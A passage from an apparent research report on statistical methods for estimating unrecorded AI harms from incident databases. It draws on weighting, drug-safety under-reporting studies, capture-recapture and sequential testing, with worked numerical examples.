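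Researchers can avoid extreme weights by narrowing the population they study. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (2025) recommends this for comparisons between treatment groups, where it makes estimates less variable. An analyst of AI harms could similarly estimate only the 100 harms of severity 10 or more, so that an extra report would add at most ten harms to the estimate. The estimate would leave out the 900 mild harms.

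Weighting cannot account for a kind of harm that nobody reports, because there is no report to weight. If another 500 people suffered harms that had no chance of being reported, the estimate would still average 1,000, although 1,500 harms had occurred. Wu (2022), in *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples*, lists a non-zero chance of selection among the assumptions needed to correct a sample of volunteers, and warns that this assumption often fails.

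An average can sometimes be right even when part of the population has no chance of being included. *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples* gives the example of a survey that recruits a city's adults at shopping centres. People who never go there cannot take part, but the average is still right if shoppers resemble everyone else. AI incidents are unlikely to meet this condition, because harms that nobody reports probably differ from the rest in severity and visibility.

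This weighting also assumes that every report is genuine. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) shows that reports can reveal a group's harm rate if the analyst knows or assumes how often harmed and unharmed people each report. Suppose 200 of 1,000,000 chatbot conversations are harmful and lead to ten genuine reports, while harmless conversations lead to five false ones. With a reporting probability π of 0.05, an analyst who weights all 15 reports by 20 gets 300 harms. Subtracting the five false reports first gives the correct 200, but this requires knowing the rate of false reports as well as π.

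### Where the probabilities could come from

In an ordinary random survey, the researchers choose the selection probabilities, so they know the weights. Volunteers select themselves, and Wu explains that researchers cannot tell from the answers alone how likely each person was to take part. Researchers usually estimate these probabilities by comparing the volunteers with a random sample of the population. If 2% of women under 30 volunteered, for example, each of those volunteers' answers would count as 50.

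This requires the recorded characteristics, such as age and sex, to explain who volunteers. *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”* calls this condition "selection at random". The random sample must record the same characteristics. For an incident database, an exact equivalent would be a random sample of harm events. Anyone who could draw such a sample from all uses of AI could estimate the harm rate without weighting any reports.

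A reporting probability measured in one setting is therefore most useful if it also applies in others. Drug safety researchers have measured many such probabilities, and their results show how much they vary.

### Comparing reports with active monitoring

Drug regulators rely heavily on *spontaneous reports*, which doctors and patients submit when they suspect a drug has caused a side effect. In active monitoring, researchers instead look for side effects in a defined group, for example by telephoning every patient. The share of the side effects found this way that also appears among the spontaneous reports is an estimate of π.

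*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that allowed such a comparison. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. At the median, π is 0.06, so 100 reports represent about 1,700 side effects. With 82% under-reporting they represent about 560, and with 98% they represent 5,000. When under-reporting is high, a small change in its rate has a large effect on the multiplier, which doubles when the rate rises from 98% to 99%.

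Severe side effects are not always much more likely to be reported. In five of the general practice studies, median under-reporting was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones, so the report counts would be multiplied by 20 and 5 respectively. But in five hospital studies, median under-reporting was 95% even for the more serious side effects. In nineteen studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, it was 85%.

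In *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*, Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues examined toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction usually caused by a drug. Canada's national monitoring programme received 25 reports of it between 1995 and 2000. The researchers estimated from hospital discharge records that 674 cases had occurred, so only about 4% had led to a report.

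The figure of 674 is uncertain. The discharge code covered 4,349 cases of several conditions, and the researchers estimated that 15.5% of them were toxic epidermal necrolysis. They also contacted 22 burn centres, 14 of which reported a total of 250 cases. Using 250 instead of 674 raises the reported share from 4% to 10% and lowers the multiplier from 27 to 10. The 10% is probably too high, because the count of 250 leaves out patients at the other eight centres and in ordinary hospitals.

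Other studies of severe reactions found much higher reporting rates. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022), one Australian hospital had submitted reports for 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. In another Australian study, hospitals' own reporting systems contained 44% of 222 severe allergic reactions to antimicrobial drugs. These rates give multipliers of 1.4 and 2.3. The difference from Canada may be partly because it is easier to report to a hospital's own system than to a national programme.

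### Why one multiplier for all harms misleads

An analyst who knows only the overall reporting probability can still estimate the total number of harms correctly. In the 1,000-harm example, there are 28 reports, so the overall multiplier is 1,000/28, or about 35.7. But applying this multiplier to every report gives the wrong mix of harms.

| Severity | True number of harms | Reports | Estimate with one multiplier |
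|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 9 | 321 |
| 10 | 90 | 9 | 321 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 357 |
| Total | 1,000 | 28 | 1,000 |

The average severity remains 39 because multiplying every report by the same number does not change an average. The estimated total also becomes inaccurate when the mix of harms changes. If 20 severe harms occurred the next year instead of 10, and nothing else changed, the estimated total would rise by 357.

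*Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (2022) shows the same problem in real data on eye drops. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, who wrote it, work for the company that collected the reports. The company had received 75 reports of side effects from 195 million daily doses of a glaucoma drug sold in 13 countries. In Peru, researchers telephoned 246 patients three times over 60 days and recorded 94 side effects in about 14,800 doses. Per dose, the spontaneous reports contained about 0.006% as many side effects as the calls did, so each report represents about 16,600 side effects.

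All 94 side effects from the calls were mild, but 16 of the 75 spontaneous reports described moderate ones. If the multiplier of 16,600 applied to those 16, the callers should have found about 20 moderate side effects, but they found none. Eye irritation made up 81% of the side effects from the calls and 25% of those in the reports. By these figures, eye irritation was about a twelfth as likely to be reported as the drug's other side effects.

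The 0.006% is a rough figure, since the calls covered one country and some of the doses sold were probably never used. Asking patients directly also brings up discomforts that few would think to report. An AI company that asked its users about every bad experience would similarly find a very low reporting probability, partly because it would be using a broader definition of harm than an incident database does.

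Severity is only one influence on reporting. In a survey described by Aung and colleagues, 76% of doctors said that a side effect being already well known was a reason not to report it. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies. Three found a link between education and reporting, and in all three, better-educated patients were more likely to report. Weighting that corrects only for severity would therefore still undercount familiar side effects and those of less educated patients.

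Multipliers also go out of date. Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, found that reports per 10,000 patients with prescriptions rose from 5.6 in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018. Over the years studied, reports of non-serious side effects increased roughly tenfold, while reports of serious ones stayed about level. The likely cause is a European rule that made drug companies forward all non-serious reports, with a transition period that ended in November 2017. An analyst who used the same multiplier for both years would have concluded that side effects more than doubled. Dubrall and colleagues assume that most older studies of under-reporting no longer apply.

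Reporting probabilities differ just as widely in other fields. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites a French study in which police had recorded 38% of road casualties, and one from Hyderabad in which only 2.3% of non-fatal injuries treated in outpatient clinics had been reported to the police. Correcting for underreporting would mean multiplying the police counts by 2.7 and 43, respectively.

Surveys of victims can also measure how often people report incidents. In *Understanding Human and Interface Design Factors in Canadian Cybercrime Reporting* (2026), participants had reported 127 of 411 cyber incidents, or 31%. Most of those reports did not go to a public database, because people often contacted the companies involved and rarely used Canada's dedicated reporting services. Researchers surveying people about AI harms would need to ask where they had reported them, and would miss victims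 who did not know AI was involved.

For AI, the closest comparison with active monitoring is the study of chatbots and self-harm by Mengesha and colleagues. Their estimate for 2025 implies about 670,000 harmful conversations for each of AIID's six individual cases. This multiplier would be much too high for deaths, which are far more likely to make the news.

AI companies could measure π more directly by reviewing conversations chosen at random, regardless of complaints, and checking how many of the harmful ones had led to a complaint. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes rat inspections in New York, some of which follow residents' reports while others cover randomly chosen blocks. The city's data do not separate the two, so the researchers treated inspections clustered in the same block as the random ones.

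Suppose 100 buildings have rats and residents report 20 of them. If the city inspected a random half of all its buildings, it would find 50 with rats, including 10 that residents had reported, which gives the correct reported share of 20%. If the city also inspected the other 10 reported buildings and the analyst included them, the reported share would be 20 out of 60, or 33%. A company that mixed random reviews with reviews prompted by complaints would overestimate π in the same way.

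### Using repeat reports of the same event

Liu and colleagues estimate reporting rates from the reports themselves, without active monitoring. The first report about a fallen tree shows that the tree exists. From then on, they count further reports until an inspector arrives, the city issues a work order or 100 days pass, whichever comes first. Adding up the results for all trees of the same kind gives the reporting rate:

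λ = total later reports / total observation time.

Suppose the city observes three fallen trees for 10, 20 and 30 days after their first reports. It receives two more reports about the first tree, one about the second and none about the third. That is three reports in 60 days of observation, or 0.05 per tree per day, so the first report of a fallen tree arrives 20 days after it falls, on average.

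The calculation leaves out the first reports because the city only knows about trees that have been reported at least once. Including them would give 6/60 = 0.1 per day, twice the correct rate. Ending the observation at the last report also inflates the rate, because it leaves out the quiet period that follows. In simulations with a true rate of 2, Liu and colleagues got estimates between 2.0 and 2.04 with the correct end point, but around 9 when they stopped at the last report. Inspectors can respond faster to trees with more reports without biasing the result, as long as the end of the observation depends only on reports already received.

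Repeat reports can help distinguish cases in which the same number of trees are reported. In the previous section's example, the city learned of the same number of trees whether 10 or 66 fell each day. Including repeats, it would receive about 10 reports a day if 10 trees fell and 6.6 if 66 fell.

To get weights from λ, an analyst also has to know how long problems last. A problem that lasts t days has a reporting probability of π = 1 − e^(−λt), by the previous section's formula. With λ = 0.05, π is 0.78 for trees that lie in the street for 30 days and 0.39 for those that lie there for ten. Each reported tree then represents 1.3 trees in the first case and 2.5 in the second. The analyst cannot learn from repeat reports how long unreported trees stay there. Liu and colleagues did not need this information because they wanted to measure reporting delays, not the total number of trees.

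### Results from New York and Chicago

The New York data contained 223,416 requests about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. The city had identified repeat reports only for the trees it inspected, so the researchers left out requests about other trees. They also removed repeat calls by the same person, using anonymised names, phone numbers and email addresses. This left 81,638 incidents. In Chicago they used 949,352 requests about matters such as streets and water.

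More dangerous problems had higher reporting rates in both cities. In New York, residents reported hazardous trees at about 3.3 times the rate of illegal damage to trees. For one type of hazardous tree, the estimated delay before the first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. For one type of problem with roots, sewers or pavements, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Differences between smaller areas were larger, such as the threefold gap between downtown Manhattan and Queens mentioned earlier. New York's reporting rates were higher in areas with more people per square mile, higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents. Reporting rates also varied widely between areas of Chicago, though some of the links with demographics were different.

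Manhattan had the fewest reports per incident of any borough, 1.12 compared with 1.31 in Queens. But inspectors reached half of Manhattan's incidents within 2.25 days, compared with 5.5 in Queens, which left less time for a second report. Dividing by observation time reverses the ranking, so the lower average does not show that Manhattan residents report less.

Liu and colleagues tested the New York estimates using data from Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit the city on 4 August 2020. The parks department received 15,266 requests that day, compared with about 200 on a normal day. Since the researchers knew roughly when the trees had fallen, they could compare actual reporting delays with the model's predictions. Across 30 groups of incidents sorted by predicted delay, the correlation between average predicted and average actual delays was 0.88. For single incidents it was only 0.20, but individual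 delays would vary a lot even if every estimated reporting rate were correct. A second test, which predicted the time between first and second reports, gave a similar result.

The storm test supports the estimated delays, but it does not measure how many trees went unreported, because it included only incidents that residents reported within ten days. The main model also assumes that about 66% of incidents could not receive a second report, for example because they were personal requests or officials had marked the site. For these incidents, repeat reports provide no evidence about how likely the first report was.

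### Would repeat reports work for AI harms?

AIID groups dated reports under each incident, which suits this method, but the method also requires people to report independently, and journalists often follow up or copy each other's stories. Suppose ten AI incidents each stay newsworthy for ten days after the first article, and journalists who discover them independently publish two more articles in total. The reporting rate is 2 articles over 100 incident-days, or 0.02 per day, which gives each incident an 18% chance of coverage. If other outlets copy the stories and the total rises to 50 articles, the estimated rate becomes 0.5 per day and the estimated chance of coverage rises to 99%, although the true chance is still 18%.

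Many AI harms also leave nothing for a second person to find. A fallen tree stays in the street, where new people pass it every day, but a harmful answer in a private conversation usually has one witness. Liu and colleagues say their method does not easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat or food poisoning, because the people affected are likely to talk to each other.

They suggest software bugs as a better application, since separate users can encounter the same bug. User complaints about persistent faults in AI products also suit the method for this reason. For example, an airline's chatbot might keep inventing the same refund policy until the company corrects it. Suppose a company knows of 40 such faults from complaints and receives 60 further complaints about them over a total of 1,200 days of observation, which gives a reporting rate of 0.05 per day. If faults last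 30 days whether or not anyone complains, π is 0.78, and the company can estimate that about 51 faults occurred, including 11 that nobody reported.

The company would have to remove repeat complaints by the same user, as the researchers did in New York, and complaints that users copied from social media. It would also be counting faults instead of harm events. One fault could give thousands of customers the wrong refund policy, so to calculate a harm rate, the company would need to estimate separately how many people each fault affected.

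The estimate can be much too low if some faults are far harder to notice than others. Suppose 100 obvious faults each attract 0.1 complaints a day, 100 obscure ones each attract 0.002, and all of them last 30 days. The company would hear about 95 of the obvious faults and six of the obscure ones. Nearly all the repeat complaints would concern obvious faults, so the pooled reporting rate would be about 0.096 per day and the estimated total about 107 instead of 200. Separate rates would help only if the company could tell the two kinds apart, and it would have to estimate the rate for obscure faults from just six of them, probably with no repeat complaints.

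## Estimating missing incidents from the overlap between databases

The overlap between two databases can help estimate how many incidents both missed. If most of the incidents in one database also appear in the other, both have probably missed only a few, whereas very little overlap suggests that they have missed many.

Ecologists developed this method, called *capture–recapture*, to count animals. Suppose a researcher catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and releases them. A week later she catches 80 fish and finds marks on 20. Since a quarter of the second catch has marks, about a quarter of all the fish probably do too, so the lake holds about 400.

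For incidents, each database takes the place of a catch. Suppose the first contains n₁ incidents, the second contains n₂, and m incidents are in both. The second database then contains a share m/n₁ of the incidents in the first. If it contains the same share of all N incidents, n₂/N equals m/n₁, and so

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

The method is attractive because it does not require the analyst to know any reporting probability. But its formula depends on four assumptions, and AI incident data fit none of them well.

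### What the formula assumes

The population has to be *closed*. In a lake, this means no fish arrive or leave between the two catches. For incidents, it means both databases cover the same period, places and kinds of harm. Suppose 100 incidents happen every month. One database covers January to September, the other covers April to December, and each contains a random fifth of the incidents in its period. Each has 180 incidents and they share 24, so the formula gives 1,350, although only 1,200 occurred.

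The analyst also has to identify correctly which incidents appear in both databases. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur and two databases contain 200 each, 40 of them shared. The formula gives the correct total, 200 × 200/40 = 1,000. An analyst who missed ten of the shared incidents would get 200 × 200/30 ≈ 1,333, and one who found all 40 but also matched ten pairs of different incidents would get 200 × 200/50 = 800.

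Matching takes judgement, because news stories about the same event can differ. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, describe an Amazon warehouse where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline mentions 54 workers being treated, and another mentions 24 being sent to hospital. Russo and colleagues developed software to help AIID's editors link such reports. It ranks existing incidents by how closely their text resembles a new report, so that an editor can check the most likely matches first.

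The third assumption is that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident's presence in one does not change its chance of being in the other. If the second database's editors copied another 60 incidents from the first, their list would grow to 260 incidents, 100 of them shared, and the estimate would fall from 1,000 to 520. If they instead left out half of the shared incidents because the first database already covered them, their list would shrink to 180, with 20 shared, and the estimate would rise to 1,800.

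Finally, every incident should have the same chance of entering a given database. AI harms violate this assumption, since a viral chatbot failure can be thousands of times more likely than a biased credit score to be recorded.

### Newsworthy and obscure incidents

Suppose 3,000 incidents occur, 600 of them newsworthy and 2,400 obscure. Newsworthy incidents enter list A with probability 0.6 and list B with probability 0.45. For obscure incidents, the probabilities are about 0.017 and 0.0125. Within each kind of incident, the two lists are independent, and the analyst makes no errors in matching incidents between them.

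| | Incidents | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsworthy | 600 | 360 | 270 | 162 |
| Obscure | 2,400 | 40 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3,000 | 400 | 300 | 162.5 |

The formula gives a total of 400 × 300/162.5, or about 740 incidents. The two lists together contain 538 different incidents, so the analyst would conclude that about 200 are missing, when the true number is almost 2,500.

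The estimate is too low because list A consists mostly of newsworthy incidents, which list B is also likely to contain. List B has 41% of the incidents on list A but only 10% of all incidents. The usual 95% confidence interval, about 680 to 800, would make the estimate look precise.

If pA and pB are an incident's chances of entering the two lists, the formula gives on average about

N / (1 + Cov(pA, pB) / (E[pA] × E[pB])).

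In the example, the covariance is 0.041 and the average chances are 0.133 and 0.1, so the estimate is the true total divided by about 4.1. The covariance is zero if even one of the lists is equally likely to include every incident. If list B were a random 10% of the 3,000 incidents, its 300 incidents would include 40 of the 400 on list A, and the estimate would be correct however selective list A was.

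Estimating each kind of incident separately would also work in principle. For the newsworthy ones, the formula gives 360 × 270/162 = 600. But the lists share an average of only 0.5 obscure incidents. About 60% of the time they would share none, and the formula would divide by zero. With one shared incident, it would give about 1,200, and with two, about 600. The analyst would also need some way to tell which incidents were obscure.

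The estimate of 740 is still a better lower bound than the 538 recorded incidents if all the errors make the overlap too large. Missed matches make the overlap too small, which raises the estimate, so an analyst who is unsure of the matching cannot treat 740 as a lower bound.

### Three or more lists

With three lists, an incident can have any of eight patterns, from being on all three to being on none. The analyst knows the counts for seven patterns and must estimate the eighth, the number of incidents on none of the lists. The third list lets the analyst measure some dependence between lists. For example, among incidents on list C, the analyst can check whether those on list A are more likely than the others to be on list B.

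A *log-linear model* can then assume that A and B are just as strongly related among incidents that are not on C. If n₁₀₁ is the number of incidents on A and C but not B, and so on, the estimated number on no list is

n₀₀₀ = (n₁₁₁ × n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁) / (n₁₁₀ × n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁).

Suppose the 3,000 incidents can also appear on a third list, C, with probability 0.5 if they are newsworthy and 0.015 if they are obscure. The three lists contain about 638 different incidents, and the formula gives an estimate of 212 missing ones. The estimated total rises from 740 to 850, still less than a third of the true total. Most incidents on C are newsworthy, so lists A and B look almost unrelated among them, with an odds ratio of 1.5. Among the incidents not on C, which are mostly obscure, the odds ratio is 17.

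*On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies* (2023) shows that log-linear models rule out many possible totals, even when more lists make many more models available. Users may believe that the data rule out those totals, when only the form of the model does. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) adds that log-linear models need overlap between all combinations of lists, and that their main assumption becomes harder to interpret with more than three lists.

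An alternative in the same paper is to record every feature that affects an incident's chance of being listed and to assume that the lists are independent among incidents with the same features. For AI harms, those features would include at least language, country, severity and type of victim.

*Latent-class models* do not require the analyst to record these features. They assume that incidents fall into several hidden classes, and that the lists are independent within each class. They estimate the classes from which lists each incident appears on. Suppose a model estimates that incidents in one class have a 50% chance of entering each of four lists, and incidents in another have a 10% chance. An incident in the first class has about a 6% chance of missing all four lists, so 100 recorded incidents represent about 107 in total. In the second class that chance is 66%, so 100 recorded incidents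 represent about 291.

This model would suit the 3,000-incident example, which has two classes, but there would be very little data to fit it. Even with a fourth list similar to the third, only about three obscure incidents would appear on more than one list. The estimate of how many obscure incidents are missing would depend heavily on those three, and the model could not identify them.

None of these methods can detect incidents that have no chance of entering any list. If another 5,000 harms occurred in private and left no record, the lists and every estimate made from them would stay the same.

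### Deaths in the Central Mediterranean

Researchers have used *multiple-systems estimation*, a method that relies on several overlapping lists, to estimate deaths in wars, including those in Kosovo, Peru and Sudan. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) applies it to migrants who died or went missing at sea. AI incidents present a similar problem, because in both cases one incident can harm one person or hundreds, and if an incident goes unrecorded, its victims aren't counted either.

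They used the Missing Migrants Project, a database run by the UN's International Organization for Migration (IOM). It recorded 1,562 deadly incidents on this route between February 2014 and December 2025, in which 25,712 people died or went missing. Of these incidents, 35% killed one person, and the worst, in April 2015, killed 1,022.

The project's staff note the sources for each incident, and Zens and Sigman turned these notes into four lists, one for each type of source. UN and other intergovernmental bodies had reported 72% of the recorded incidents, the media 30%, non-governmental organisations 17%, and official sources such as coast guards 11%. An incident with the sources "IOM Libya, Lana News" would be on both the UN and media lists.

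The latent-class model gives each class its own reporting probabilities and distribution of deaths. One class might consist of small dinghies that sink far from any patrol, and another of large boats whose sinkings are reported by several agencies. The mix of classes can change every half-year.

| | Recorded | Median estimate | 95% credible interval | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly incidents | 1,562 | 2,482 | 2,170–2,952 | 53–72% |
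| Deaths | 25,712 | 35,521 | 31,922–41,413 | 62–81% |

The estimated chance of being recorded rises with the number of deaths, from slightly above 60% for incidents with few deaths to about 75% for larger ones. By the median estimates, the missing incidents killed an average of about 11 people, compared with 16.5 for the recorded ones. Multiplying the estimated 2,482 incidents by the recorded average would give about 41,000 deaths, some 15% more than the model's median estimate. Modelling deaths and reporting together avoids this overestimate.

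The model's estimate of the overall reporting probability hardly changed over the years, but Zens and Sigman suspect that two trends offset each other. Large incidents seem to have become more likely to be recorded, while the average incident became smaller and therefore harder to detect. They estimate that most of the unrecorded deaths occurred between 2014 and 2016.

They repeated the analysis with three and five lists, with four ways of dividing time, and with 243 alternative sets of starting assumptions. Most results stayed within or close to the original intervals. The main exception, a version with five lists, gave 34,060 to 45,075 deaths but depended on few overlapping records.

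These checks cannot address the study's main weakness, which is that one organisation compiled all four lists. If the IOM's staff learned of a sinking from a UN agency, they may not have noted that a newspaper had also reported it. Zens and Sigman acknowledge this and say their estimates measure only what the project failed to record. They suggest auditing individual incidents for sources the staff left out.

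Such omissions could have a large effect. The four percentages total 130%, so at least about 70% of the recorded incidents have only one type of source. Zens and Sigman expect missing source notes to make the estimated number of unrecorded incidents too low, but the two-list formula suggests they would make it too high. In the earlier example, removing half of the shared incidents from the second list raised the estimate from 1,000 to 1,800. If the staff often stopped after finding one source, the true number of unrecorded incidents could be well below the estimate.

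Another likely error makes the estimate too low rather than too high. Journalists sometimes repeat official reports, and this copying makes the overlap too large if the latent classes do not account for it. The data do not show which error is larger. Zens and Sigman accept that every method of this kind relies on assumptions that cannot be tested, citing *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021).

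### Applying the method to AI incident databases

Nobody appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate for AI incidents. Abraham and colleagues compared trends over time in AIID and in California's records of self-driving car collisions, but did not match individual crashes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, states that none of its counts estimates how common such failures are.

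The formula could be misleading for the chatbot and self-harm data. For 2025, AIID had six individual cases and AIM had three. The formula gives a total of 18 cases if one case was in both databases (6 × 3/1), but only 9 if two were. Almost all of the 4 million harmful conversations that Mengesha and colleagues estimated had practically no chance of entering either database, so the overlap provides no information about them.

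*Whose Risks Count?* has already done the necessary matching for AI incidents in general. It combined 2,872 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC with 6,129 that came only from AIM. The estimate depends on how many of the 2,872 were also in AIM. The estimated total would be about 12,000 if 2,000 of them were, and about 38,000 if only 500 were.

Neither figure would be reliable, because the databases depend on the same news coverage. According to Richards and colleagues, AIID and AIAAIC both draw mainly on news and trade media, and AIM uses only news outlets. Some entries also pass from one database to another. Agarwal and Nene list AIAAIC as the submitter of 25 of the 657 incidents that AIID held in May 2024. Both kinds of dependence increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

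Differences in definition have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. AIAAIC includes controversies, such as scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions. Agarwal and Nene say this example does not meet the OECD's definition of an incident. Suppose two databases again contain 200 of 1,000 incidents each and share 40, but the second also has 100 entries that the first would never accept. The estimate rises to 200 × 300/40 = 1,500, although only 1,000 incidents meet both definitions. To avoid this, an analyst would have to apply one definition to every entry before matching.

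Matching errors probably also make the estimate too high. *Whose Risks Count?* told its language models to keep records apart when unsure, because a missed match only leaves a duplicate, while a wrong match erases an incident. This rule suits a catalogue, but in capture–recapture each missed match inflates the estimated total. AIID and AIAAIC also had only six data fields in common when Agarwal and Nene compared them, and these did not include the country, which would help to tell similar incidents apart.

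Even with perfect matching and a single definition, we could at best use the three databases to estimate how many AI incidents the media covered. A harm that no journalist wrote about will almost never enter any of them, so adding AIAAIC to AIID and AIM does little to reveal it.

### Lists that a credible attempt would need

A better study would use lists that depend on different people's decisions. For deepfake scams in one country in one year, it could combine court filings, insurance claims, complaints to police or banks, and press reports. A victim too embarrassed to speak to a journalist might still file an insurance claim, and one without insurance might still complain to a bank.

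These lists would not be fully independent either. Journalists find stories in court filings, which increases the overlap. Victims whose insurer has paid them have less reason to sue, which reduces it. With four lists, a model could allow for some of this dependence. The lists would also have to count the same unit, since a class action can cover thousands of victims and an insurance claim usually covers one.

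Some of the data are already public. Paeth and colleagues mention a Database of AI Litigation, and the OECD plans to add court rulings and public submissions to AIM. Researchers could treat these as separate lists only if AIM recorded every source through which it learned of each incident. Otherwise their study would have the same weakness as the one on migrant deaths.

Complaints and insurance claims are harder to obtain. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that many companies collect user complaints and bug reports but are reluctant to document harms, because victims could use the records against the companies in court. McGregor, who founded AIID, had hoped that companies and governments would share incident data, but eight years later few do. A regulator with access to the records could match them by name, date and amount, and publish only the number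 of incidents in each combination of lists. Four lists would produce 15 numbers, with no personal details.

The study would still miss victims who never reported the fraud to anyone. It would also miss those who did not realise that AI was involved, unless someone checked ordinary fraud records for signs of AI use.

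## Comparing groups and products using reports alone

An analyst can sometimes tell whether one group of users suffers more harm than another without estimating the total number of harms, as capture–recapture aims to do. Suppose a chatbot has a million adult users and a million teenage users, and the company receives 40 genuine reports of harm from adults and 80 from teenagers. If both groups report the same share of their harms, that share cancels out of the comparison, and the harm rate for teenagers is twice that for adults. For the same reason, an analyst can compare two years if the share of harms reported stays the same.

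### A group's share of reports and its share of users

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu, Raji and Recht turn this idea into a method for finding groups that a system harms unusually often, such as older applicants to a lender. They compare a group's share of the reports with its share of the users. If teenagers are 20% of a chatbot's users but send 35% of the reports, they are over-represented by a factor of 0.35/0.20 = 1.75. This factor equals the number of reports per teenage user divided by the number of reports per user overall.

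To get from reports to harm, they define the *report-to-incidence ratio* as the number of reports divided by the number of harm events. It differs from the reporting probability because false reports count too, so it can exceed 1. Reports per user equal the harm rate times this ratio. The group's *relative risk*, meaning its harm rate divided by the average harm rate, is therefore

relative risk = over-representation / (group's report-to-incidence ratio / average ratio).

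If the over-representation is at least β and the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, then the relative risk is at least β/b. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the group's harm rate is at least 1.4 times the average. If b could be as high as 1.75, differences in reporting could explain the whole excess.

Comparing a group with the average for all users makes the gap look smaller than comparing it with everyone else, because the average includes the group itself. If teenagers are 20% of users and have 1.4 times the average harm rate, the rate for everyone else is (1 − 0.2 × 1.4)/0.8 = 0.9 times the average. Teenagers then suffer harm at 1.56 times the rate of other users.

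The bound works in one direction only, so the method can miss the groups that find it hardest to complain. Suppose a chatbot harms Spanish speakers at twice the average rate, but they are half as likely as the average user to report a harm. Their share of reports then equals their share of users, and the method does not flag them.

### Testing as the reports arrive

Reports arrive one at a time, and a company should not wait for thousands before it acts. But an analyst who runs an ordinary significance test after every report will eventually get a false alarm. A *sequential test* limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the analyst checks the data.

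Dai and colleagues recommend a test that works like a series of bets. Suppose people over 65 are 10% of users, and the analyst wants to know whether they are over-represented by more than a factor of β = 2, meaning they send more than 20% of reports. The analyst starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the next report will come from this group. With the largest stake the test allows, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.8, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8.

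If the group sends exactly 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the group sends less than 20%, the analyst loses money on average. In either case, the chance that $1 ever grows to $10 is at most 10%, which limits the chance of a false alarm if the analyst flags the group at $10. To test 29 groups at once and keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 10%, the analyst bets on each group separately and flags a group only when its $1 reaches $290.

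If people over 65 actually sent half of the reports, the money would typically grow by 20% per report and pass $290 after about 31 reports. The real test would take somewhat longer because it starts with a stake of zero and adjusts the stake after each report.

The paper also tests a simpler rule, which flags a group when its number of reports exceeds the expected number by a wide enough margin. One version guarantees the false-alarm limit for any number of reports. A second version uses a smaller margin and flags groups sooner, but its guarantee is only approximate. With both versions and with the betting test, a large group triggers an alarm sooner than a small one that is equally over-represented.

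### Vaccine side effects and mortgage refusals

Dai and colleagues tried the tests on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk. The reports came from VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects, and government vaccination figures gave each group's share of the vaccinated population. The tests covered 29 groups defined by age and sex, with a 10% limit on false alarms and β = 2.

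| Test | Reports before it flagged men aged 18–29 | Reports before it flagged boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Betting | 61 (23 March 2021) | 241 (8 May) |
| Counting, exact guarantee | 69 (28 March) | 530 (30 May) |
| Counting, approximate guarantee | 34 (22 February) | 256 (10 May) |

Boys were flagged later, at least partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. The order of the reports also affected how soon the tests flagged a group. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the betting test flagged a group within 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles, and the exact counting test did so in about 20.

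The researchers chose β = 2 on the assumption that, in every group, vaccinated people without myocarditis would file reports of it at no more than twice the average reporting rate. Under that assumption, false reports alone could not explain the excess that triggered the alarm on 23 March, so some cases among young men had to be real. The alarm did not establish that young men had twice the average risk. The researchers also knew in advance which side effect to look for, although they point out that doctors had begun to publish cases in early 2021.

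Their second experiment used 2019 data on 183,000 mortgage applicants at three large US lenders. The harm was a refused loan for an applicant whose debts were low relative to income. No complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them in three ways and checked whether the tests flagged groups that lenders had in fact refused unusually often. They defined 115 groups by race, sex and age. These are the average results for the betting test:

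| Refused applicants who report | Largest true b | Reports needed at β = 1.2 | True relative risk of first group flagged | Reports needed at β = 1.8 | True relative risk of first group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly those with healthy finances | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All of them | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly those with poor finances | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

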